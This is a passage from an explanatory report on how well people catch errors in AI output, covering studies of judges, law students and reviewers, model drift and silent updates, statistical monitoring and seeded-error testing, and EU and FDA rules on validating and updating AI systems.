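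Nobody can observe what a person who stayed in jail would have done if released, so it is hard to tell whether these decisions were right. Random assignment solves part of this problem because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit a crime if released. If more released people commit crimes in one group, the judge must have required bail from fewer of the risky people in that group. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in mistakes between the groups, though not the total number in either.

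Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because they would have required cash bail from people who would not have offended. The judge evidently did not follow bad advice blindly but also gained nothing measurable from good advice. The analysis used interim data from one county and one scoring system.

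Other research finds that risk scores have modest effects. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges often departed from the score and its influence declined over the years. The review found little sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut. In the laboratory, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found that advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm.

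Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss work by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom improved on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or certain violent charges. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A judge who often overrides the algorithm is not necessarily a good reviewer, so an office that counts overrides without checking whether they were right could reward the wrong judges.

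The findings on judges offer only limited reassurance about language models. A judge at a bail hearing has information that the risk score leaves out, and can easily form a separate opinion. A lawyer who reads a fluent AI summary of a 400-page file may have no other information until she opens the file.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The best-known summary of the early experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on decisions and better on creative tasks. Combinations also did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and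 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The analysis does not show that human review is useless, because most of the experiments were not designed to test it as a safeguard. They also predate current models. The combined results from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall gain or loss.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises the meta-analysis and adds experiments with language models. In the first, 192 online workers answered difficult questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. They got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. Workers who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers got 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

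In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers had more time and better resources. Over several weeks, they answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. After reading an answer from GPT-4, they could check it online. Checking made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. This suggests confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what you already think. The freelancers were not specialists, so a practising lawyer might do better, and the models are now old. But people who use AI for questions they can't answer themselves are in a similar position to the freelancers.

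Recchia's team also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both people working alone and the chatbot by itself. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had asked fewer follow-up questions than those who got it wrong. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy can raise the total score, but it does not catch the chatbot's errors on questions the person can't answer.

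The Wisconsin results also differ from the pattern in the meta-analysis, because the judge was more accurate than the recommendations but did no better with them than without them. A study of debt cases differed in the opposite way, because its reviewers did well with an AI tool that was more accurate than they were.

### Debt cases that nobody contests

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can enter a default judgment for the other side. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's staff are usually the only people who might notice a defect in the claim. They review up to 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes on average to check more than a dozen requirements in each.

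*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 4% of the cases, major defects, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented a judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. Staff had missed these problems in ordinary review, without AI advice.

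The team then built an AI tool, the Default Assistant, and tested it with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. A random half of the students saw the assistant's recommendations with links to the evidence. Their accuracy in judging the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher than the other students', and they worked 26% faster.

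Errors fell most, by 62%, on the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Time spent fell most, by 34%, on checking whether the last payment was recent enough to allow the lawsuit. These are the largest gains on any single requirement, so they overstate the benefit for a whole case.

The 62% also includes two kinds of error with different consequences. The table shows the counts behind this figure, calculated from the published rates. The table also includes the requirement that the company ask for no more money than it claimed in its complaint, for which total errors fell by only 5%.

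| Errors in 204 reviews | Charge-off balance, without AI | Charge-off balance, with AI | Amount requested, without AI | Amount requested, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects missed | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 7 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Sound cases rejected | 26 of 190 | 9 of 190 | 13 of 186 | 18 of 186 |
| All errors | 29 | 11 | 20 | 19 |

When students checked the charge-off balance, 17 of the 18 errors the assistant prevented were wrong rejections of sound cases. When they checked the amount requested, the assistant helped them find six more defects but led to five more wrong rejections. A missed defect can make someone pay money they do not owe, whereas a wrong rejection may only delay a valid claim. The assistant may therefore have protected defendants more on the amount requested, even though it reduced errors less there. However, there were so few defects that chance could explain much of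 the difference.

### Why the recommendations helped

The assistant worked best when students had to find a specific fact, such as a date or an address, in files that averaged about 55 pages. Instead of searching the file themselves, they could go straight to the passage the assistant cited and confirm the fact there. Across all the requirements, students averaged about 37 seconds on each with the assistant, compared with about 49 without it.

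The order of the assistant's steps also made its recommendations easier to trust. It first selected pages and had a language model copy the relevant quotations and tables. Software then searched for each one in the original file and discarded any it could not find. The model wrote its recommendation only after this check, using the remaining passages. This made it hard to support a recommendation with an invented quotation, though the model could still choose the wrong passage or misinterpret it.

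Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if people and the assistant make different mistakes.

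The evidence will not transfer to every legal task, because some questions, such as whether a contract clause is fair, have no single passage that settles them. A highlighted quotation also does not show what the tool left out, so a later page might contradict it without the reviewer noticing. The students used the assistant for only a few hours, too short a time to show whether they would keep checking it. Worledge and colleagues plan to study its use in the court for a year.

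### Who has taken part in tests of the remedies

Researchers have proposed many ways to help reviewers catch more errors but have usually tested them on people who are easier to recruit than lawyers or judges.

| Remedy | People studied |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgment first | Online workers, freelancers and veterinary radiologists |
| Requiring a correction as well as a flag | Online workers |
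| Explanations | Mostly law students, freelancers and online workers |
| Warnings and training | Volunteers for warnings; practising judges for training |
| Incentives | Online workers and students |
| A second reader | Peer reviewers and law students, without a controlled comparison |
| Limits on workload | Laboratory volunteers; court staff without a controlled comparison |

The experiment that trained judges did not measure what share of errors they caught. So none of the evidence below directly estimates how much a remedy would help a practising lawyer, judge or scientist catch errors in AI output.

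### Recording one's own judgment first

If a reviewer decides before she sees the AI's answer, the answer can't influence her first opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of making people think before accepting an answer. Online workers were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI system. Together, the three methods made the workers less likely to accept wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. The workers also liked these methods less, which could make the methods hard to keep using in an office.

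*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) reports a less encouraging experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at recognising good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues also recorded how likely they thought each answer was before they saw the AI's choice. They still became more confident in wrong answers after seeing it, so this step was not enough on its own to prevent the problem. The experiment can't show whether the step helped, because every freelancer did it.

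Recording an opinion before seeing the tool's output suits decisions that the reviewer could make without the tool. A benefits official can read the application and write "approve" or "refuse" before the score appears. A lawyer checking whether a case exists has no useful first opinion to record and should look up the case.

### Requiring a correction as well as a flag

Requiring reviewers to supply the right answer might make them look more carefully, or might lead them to accept a wrong answer to avoid the work. In the emissions experiment, workers who had to type the correct figure did some of both. They rejected fewer figures overall, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other workers, but this advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences.

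Whether reviewers should have to supply a correction when they flag an error depends on what the flag does. If it only sends the output to a second reviewer, who can find the correct value, an easy flag is useful because false alarms do little harm. If it changes the output immediately, requiring a correction may prevent some mistakes, since a reviewer who looks for the right figure may discover that the original was correct.

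### Explanations

Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations in the AI's own words made people rely more on incorrect recommendations. They also cite work showing that people do better when an explanation gives them evidence they can check.

Their own experiment fits this pattern, but it compared the whole assistant with no AI help, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the citations. Nielsen and colleagues separated two forms of help more clearly when they gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

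Advice on how to check an answer has been less successful. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their freelancers questions they could research to test an AI model's answer. The same model had written the questions. These freelancers did no better overall than those who researched the answer without guidance. This may be partly because a model that has misunderstood a question can also suggest the wrong things to check.

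*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations on simulated parole decisions and measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This is a weak measure on its own, because agreeing with correct advice also raises the rate. To show that an explanation improves review, an experiment has to count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

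### Warnings and training

Telling people that an AI system can be wrong makes them more likely to say they noticed its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of people who received a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, about 24% and 21%. People who said afterwards that they noticed errors may not have corrected them, so these figures don't give a catch rate.

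A general warning may wear off or leave people unsure what to look for. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers who studied the Greek teachers, told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that reviewers need to see "how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". Her team is developing training based on this idea.

The best evidence on training comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

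Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. They made more requests to improve or summarise text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Courts in districts with more of these specifically trained judges resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Appeals are a rough measure of quality because a losing party may not notice an error or be able to afford an appeal. The results suggest that training can reduce the number of risky outputs a judge has to check, which may be easier than making the judge better at catching errors in them.

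### Incentives

The £0.75 bonus in the emissions experiment did not make workers more accurate. It may have been too small, especially since only one worker in ten could earn it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that many workers were already trying hard. A larger reward would not help someone who does not know the accounting rule that a figure breaks.

Accountability has had better results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some of the students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors than students accountable for neither. The students could easily read a gauge, so extra effort could help. Extra effort may also help with looking up citations, but the experiment did not include lawyers, who are already accountable for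 their filings.

### A second reader

Two people should catch more errors than one, but usually fewer than they would if their misses were unrelated. Suppose half the errors in a set of figures are garbled numbers and the other half break a definition. A reader who catches 82% of the first kind and 31% of the second catches 56.5% overall. If a second, similar reader's misses were unrelated to hers, together they would catch about 81%.

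However, both readers will find the same errors difficult to catch. Together they would catch about 97% of the garbled numbers and 52% of the definitional errors, or 75% overall. A second reader who knows the definitions would help much more than one with the same gap in knowledge. If either reader can reject a figure, two readers will also raise more false alarms. If each had a false alarm rate of 2% and their mistakes were independent, the combined rate would be nearly 4%.

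Worledge and colleagues used several research assistants to determine the correct answers for their debt cases. The first two to judge a case agreed on 88% to 100% of the judgments, depending on the requirement. The team considered this too unreliable, so they added a third assistant and used the majority answer. They did not measure how much this improved accuracy.

Adding reviewers does not help if each assumes that someone else has done the check. For the NeurIPS papers whose fabricated references got past several reviewers, assigning one person to look up every reference would probably have been more effective than adding another general reviewer.

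### Limits on workload

Evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is mixed. In the emissions experiment, the total time a worker spent had almost no raw correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. They did not assign time at random, so careful people may have worked more slowly.

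The debt study suggests that court staff had too little time. In a sample of requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for failing the requirements the researchers checked, although six had major defects. Law students without AI help rejected 73% of the cases with major defects. The students had up to ten minutes, compared with about four for court staff, but they also had a checklist and knew they were in a study. Any of these differences could have made them stricter.

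A proper review would take many more staff hours. The research assistants who applied the full guidelines took an average of 14.1 minutes per case, about ten minutes longer than court staff. For 30,000 cases a year, the difference is roughly 5,000 hours, or the work of about three full-time employees. Even with an AI tool that cut the time by a quarter, the court would need more than twice its present hours.

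Breaks are a cheaper change with some experimental support. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching the dial with half an hour of rest. Reading legal documents is more varied, so the best schedule for it could be quite different. Reviewers in workshops run by Faas and colleagues preferred judging borderline answers and looking for the AI's particular weaknesses over checking every answer in turn, which suggests another reason to vary the work. This preference doesn't show that they would catch more errors, so an office that changes its schedule should compare the catch rate before and after.

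## How to keep the model and its reviewers from getting worse

A validation test measures how well a tool and its reviewers perform on the day of the test. Six months later, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the reviewers may have stopped opening the sources. Either change can be too gradual to notice without regular measurements.

### How a sound tool starts making more errors

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or the correct answers that alters a tool's error rate. Suppliers cause some of it. Many legal and scientific tools send requests to a language model that another company hosts, and that company can change the model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Suppliers can also change safety filters, hidden instructions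 or search settings without changing the model.

A newer model can be worse at a particular job. In the drafting tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, GPT-5.1 fabricated case citations more than five times as often as the best GPT-4o version. A firm that had validated its drafting tool on the older model would have needed to test it again after upgrading.

People inside the office can do similar damage. If a clerk adds "be concise" to the prompt of a tool that summarises medical files, the summaries may stop mentioning earlier scans. If a librarian rebuilds a law firm's document index and accidentally omits one year's decisions, a tool that relies on the index may still cite real cases, but some of them will be out of date.

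The inputs can also change. A benefits tool tested on typed forms may misread handwritten letters when applicants start sending photographs of them by phone. A tool that screens abstracts may miss new studies of a disease after researchers rename it.

Sometimes only the correct answer changes. In 2018, for example, India amended its law on court orders to perform a contract, so an answer that was accurate in 2017 could be wrong after the amendment. A summary of the evidence on a drug can also become wrong when a journal retracts the main trial.

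Errors that reviewers miss can also enter the training data when approved outputs are used to train the model. Suppose a tool extracts 10,000 figures from company reports and gets 500 wrong. Half of the errors are garbled numbers and half are figures that break an accounting definition. If reviewers catch 82% of the garbled numbers and 31% of the definitional errors, the rates Beck and colleagues measured, they will miss about 45 garbled numbers and 172 definitional errors. If the office then trains the tool on the approved figures, it teaches these errors as correct answers, and nearly 80% of them are the kind its reviewers catch less often. The next version may garble fewer numbers but break the definition more often.

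A law firm can create the same problem without training a model. If it adds approved briefs to the index its drafting tool searches, a fabricated citation that one partner missed can turn up in another partner's brief and appear to come from the firm's own work.

### How reviewers get used to approving

Some of the best long-term records of people reviewing AI output come from software, because public code sites log each review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review over the same span, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

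Reviewers may have approved more AI code because the agents improved, since their developers updated them during those months. Yu and colleagues argue against this because approvals were more closely related to how many AI changes a person had already reviewed than to the date. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, but better AI code would also explain that difference. Nobody measured the quality of the code, so the reviewers may have been partly right to relax.

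*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of AI code review, found that reviewers' approval behaviour changed but found no decline in the language of their comments. A supervisor who reads a reviewer's comments could therefore miss the change.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, people who use AI tools describe checking the output less carefully. One participant checked the system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and became "mindless". Participants checked less when the stakes seemed low or time was short, which is often sensible. Some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

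Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, giving each reviewer a record of her approvals and the defects that emerged later, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. What counts as a long run depends on the tool. If 4% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, she would correct about 2.8% of outputs. She would approve 100 in a row about 6% of the time, but 200 in a row only about 0.3%.

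### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers can also become less able to do the work without the tool, even when they try as hard as before. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for finding adenomas, then used it on some days and not on others. They compared procedures done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

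The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that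 seasonal variation could have contributed, because the study covered only three months before and three months after.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using an AI tool, while using it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the tool and 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this was not a clear improvement after adjustment.

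Both studies may be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone, but an office that uses its tool every day would have little chance to recover. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest decline, because it counted polyps by estimated size rather than confirmed adenomas, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase.

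### What happened to law students

In law, the evidence comes from one randomised trial of about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes its four tasks. The students wrote a memo summarising legal materials, answered questions about the materials, wrote a second memo applying them to a set of facts, and then revised that second memo. One group had AI for the first and last tasks, and the other had it only for the last.

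According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students who had used AI on the first memo also did better when they later applied the law without it. The researchers think the AI gave them a better foundation. The result is reassuring about a single assignment, but the trial could not show what happens to lawyers who use AI for years. In the final task, some students with strong memos made them worse by revising them with AI.

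A series of experiments on simpler tasks points the other way. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had online participants solve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning. In the larger fractions experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but they chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. Participants also lost no money by giving up, and ten minutes of fractions is very different from legal work.

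Reviewers most need to be able to spot false content. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that participants who had used AI help became worse at identifying fake content on their own, while their ability to identify real content did not change. If the same happened to reviewers, they would catch fewer errors but raise no more false alarms.

In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko calls the evidence "complicated". None of these studies followed practising lawyers or scientists over months of review. An office can collect its own evidence with little extra work by having each reviewer do a few cases a month without the tool and tracking her accuracy.

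### Fixing the version and testing it again

The first safeguard is to fix the model version, so that it changes only when the office decides. Suppliers often offer both a general name that moves to the latest model and a dated name for one version. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine leading suppliers documented a version that customers could fix. None of the seven with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated version its chatbot ran. A lawyer who works in an ordinary chatbot window therefore cannot fix the version. A firm buying a specialist tool can ask the vendor to name the underlying version in the contract and give notice before changing it.

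Even when users fix the model version, they must place some trust in the supplier. None of the nine suppliers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in its published tests. Such a check is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. One person scored the suppliers and a colleague checked the evidence. The scores were based on public documents, so private contracts may offer more.

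*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. Its authors suspect a silent change, but one failure is weak evidence because a language model can answer the same prompt differently by chance.

The second safeguard is a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with known correct answers. It should include ordinary cases and past failures, and the supplier must not have seen it, because a model trained on the answers could pass the test without doing the work any better. Every test sends the questions to the supplier, so the contract should forbid training on them, and the office should reserve part of the set for testing major changes. The answers never need to leave the office. The office should also get written permission to run the tests, since six of the nine suppliers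 had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way.

Someone also has to keep the reference answers current. If a higher court overrules a case, grading against an old reference set will count the outdated answer as right and the new one as an error. Approved AI outputs should not go into the set unless someone has verified them against the sources, or the set will contain errors that reviewers missed.

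The third safeguard is to rerun the reference set after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or a large part of the document collection changes. It compares the new results with the old ones for new factual errors and other failures, but does not require identical wording. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, warns that changing the model and the prompt together carries the most risk. It is better to test the changes one at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell which one made the results worse.

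The overall score can hide a great deal. Suppose a benefits office runs 500 old applications through a new version of its tool. The old version got 480 right and the new one gets 482, which looks like a small improvement. But the new version has corrected 16 decisions and spoiled 14, and all 14 may concern self-employed applicants. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions:

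change rate = 30 / 500 = 6%

The number gives the office a reason to read those 30 cases, but it doesn't measure whether the update is good. It also doesn't capture a change in the stated reasons if the decision stayed the same. *RADE* also calls for testing each update on fresh cases that differ from the old ones, because a fixed set can't show how the tool handles new kinds of input.

### Sampling live work and deciding when to stop

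The fourth safeguard is to check a random sample of live outputs, including ones that reviewers have already approved. This can catch changes that the reference set misses, such as applicants starting to send photographs, or the law changing without anyone updating the set's answers.

Someone has to be responsible for reading the results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from the people who watch the system's behaviour over weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned. In a small law firm the same partner may do both, but she needs separate time to watch the system because she can't see a trend in a single brief.

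The fifth safeguard is to agree in advance at what error rate the office will stop using the tool and what will replace it. Suppose an office decides that no more than 3% of outputs may be wrong after review. If its reviewers catch 70% of errors and raise no false alarms, it can tolerate an error rate of 10% before review, since 0.10 × 0.30 is 3%. If they catch only 50%, the tolerable rate falls to 6%. The office should set these figures before it depends on the tool, because later people may resist stopping it for fear of a backlog.

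The replacement might be the previous version, another validated tool or manual work. Providers eventually withdraw previous versions. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. Manual work needs people who still know how to do it, which is another reason for reviewers to practise without the tool.

Outputs the tool produced before it was stopped may still contain errors. If each record includes the model version, prompt version and date, the office can find the outputs made since the tool last passed a test and check them again.

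### How long an alarm takes

Suppose an office has 5,000 outputs a week and checks 200 at random. In a normal week about 4% of the sample is wrong, or eight outputs. Because the number varies by chance, the office needs a limit that separates ordinary variation from a real change. A common choice is three standard deviations above the baseline:

standard deviation = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 1.39 percentage points

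limit = 4% + 3 × 1.39% ≈ 8.2%

The alarm goes off at 17 or more errors. If nothing has changed, that happens by chance about once every six years.

The same limit is slow to detect a moderate rise. If the true error rate increases to 6%, the average sample has 12 errors, and only about 9.5% of weekly samples have 17 or more. The alarm would therefore take about 11 weeks on average (1/0.095) to go off. By then the tool would have produced over 1,000 more wrong outputs than usual.

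A cumulative method detects a rise in the error rate faster because it includes errors from earlier weeks. Each week, the office subtracts 10 from the number of errors, because 10 is halfway between the eight it expects at a 4% error rate and the 12 it expects at 6%. It adds the result to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches 10.

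| Week | Errors in 200 | Errors minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | +3 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | +1 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | +3 | 12: alarm |

No week here comes near 17 errors, so the ordinary limit would not have triggered an alert. The cumulative method detects a rise to 6% in about five and a half weeks on average.

The office could also check more outputs. If it checked 800 a week, the three-standard-deviation limit would fall to about 6.1%, and a rise to 6% would trigger it in roughly two weeks.

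| Method | Outputs checked a week | Average time to notice a rise to 6% | Extra wrong outputs by then | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly limit | 200 | 11 weeks | About 1,060 | About 6 years |
| Cumulative total | 200 | 5.5 weeks | About 550 | About 8 years |
| Weekly limit | 800 | 2 weeks | About 220 | About 7 years |

If each check takes five minutes, the larger sample takes 50 more hours of work a week. The cumulative method requires no extra checking, but the office has to decide in advance what size of rise matters. It is also slightly slower to detect a sudden jump. If the error rate tripled to 12%, the weekly limit would detect it in the first week about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for a running total that started at zero. An office can use both, but it will get a few more false alarms.

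These figures are accurate only if the people checking the sample find every error. If they catch only 70%, a true error rate of 4% appears as 2.8%. If the tool's error rate then rises to 6% while the checkers' catch rate falls to 47%, the chart will still show 2.8%. A flat line can therefore mean either that nothing has changed or that the tool and its checkers have both got worse, and the office can tell which only by measuring the checkers' catch rate too.

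### Measuring the reviewers

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone plants among real outputs to measure the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers find 35 of 50, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. That estimate is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. The office would need more than 300 seeded errors to narrow the interval to about five points on either side. A small firm could combine several months of results for the whole team, though it would learn less about each person.

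The office should plant errors sparingly, because reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting 50 among 5,000 outputs adds only one percentage point to the error rate. The office should also track how often reviewers wrongly change outputs it knows are correct, because a reviewer who has learned that the office is testing her can raise her catch rate by rejecting more outputs.

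The planted mistakes also have to resemble the tool's own. A reviewer may easily spot an invented case called *Smith v. Jones* but miss a real case that the tool has subtly misrepresented. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to test for this in software, where AI systems both write and check code. He compares the checker's miss rate on the writer's own errors with its miss rate on errors from an independent source:

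ratio = miss rate on the tool's own errors / miss rate on seeded errors

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers miss seeded errors and the tool's own errors equally often. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of seeded errors, but a slow second check of 1,000 outputs finds that they missed 18 of the tool's own 40 errors, or 45%. The ratio is 1.5, so the seeded test makes the reviewers look better than they are. After review, 1.8% of outputs are still wrong, rather than the expected 1.2%. The office can improve the next round of seeded errors by copying the types of error that the second check found.

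### Planting errors so that none escape

A planted error that reached a court would be a false statement the office had made on purpose. It could also spread, as the invented opinion cited in *Mata v. Avianca* did. The safest method is to use closed files. The office takes a brief from last year, plants a false quotation in a copy, and puts the copy in the reviewer's queue under a test number that the filing system will not accept. But a reviewer may recognise an old matter and check it more carefully.

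Planting errors in current work is more realistic but needs stricter controls:

- Someone other than the reviewer keeps a list of every planted error and its correct text.
- The reviewer sees a copy, while the version that the office will file or publish never contains the error.
- The software reveals the error as soon as the reviewer has made her decision, whether she caught it or not.
- Nobody can release the document until the person with the list has compared the final text with the original.

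Relying on a person to remove each planted error from the real document afterwards is not good enough, because that person could miss one. No one should plant errors in a brief due that afternoon, or in a paper whose co-authors don't know about the test. Planted citations must also stay out of the document index and the training data.

Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, though not where. If the tests are secret, reviewers could come to suspect that every mistake is a trap and not report real errors. Managers can reduce this risk by using the results first to fix the workload, training and instructions. When a whole team catches only half of the planted errors, the cause is more likely to be a bad process than careless reviewers.

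### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, including after sale. The instructions for use must include the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. If the system keeps learning, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. An office creates this risk when it trains a benefits tool on its own approved decisions.

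Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to pass relevant information to the provider, because the provider usually can't otherwise know when an official has overturned a recommendation.

Neither article sets a sample size, a minimum catch rate for reviewers or an error rate at which a system must be stopped. Abraham and Bucknall criticise AI rules for describing changes in general terms, such as "substantial", that seldom specify how much a system's behaviour must change before someone has to retest it. They propose thresholds based on measured behaviour, though their numbers are only illustrations. They also propose a duty to log every change to filters, hidden instructions and search settings.

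Article 15 will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, along with the Act's other high-risk duties. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice providers will have to comply with it from the same dates. Even then, a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a brief will generally fall outside both articles, because the high-risk category covers tools for judges rather than for the parties' lawyers.

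### The FDA's change control plans

American medical-device law deals with updates more directly. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

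The FDA's guidance asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes, the second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every six months on scans from new hospitals, as long as each version finds at least 92% of bleeds in a test set that the developers have not used. If a version falls short, the company keeps the old one. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers only changes within the device's intended use.

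The law is in force, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is a recommendation, so manufacturers can propose another approach that meets the law. It covers medical devices, but not legal or administrative tools or models that support decisions about drugs. Those drug-related models have their own draft framework.

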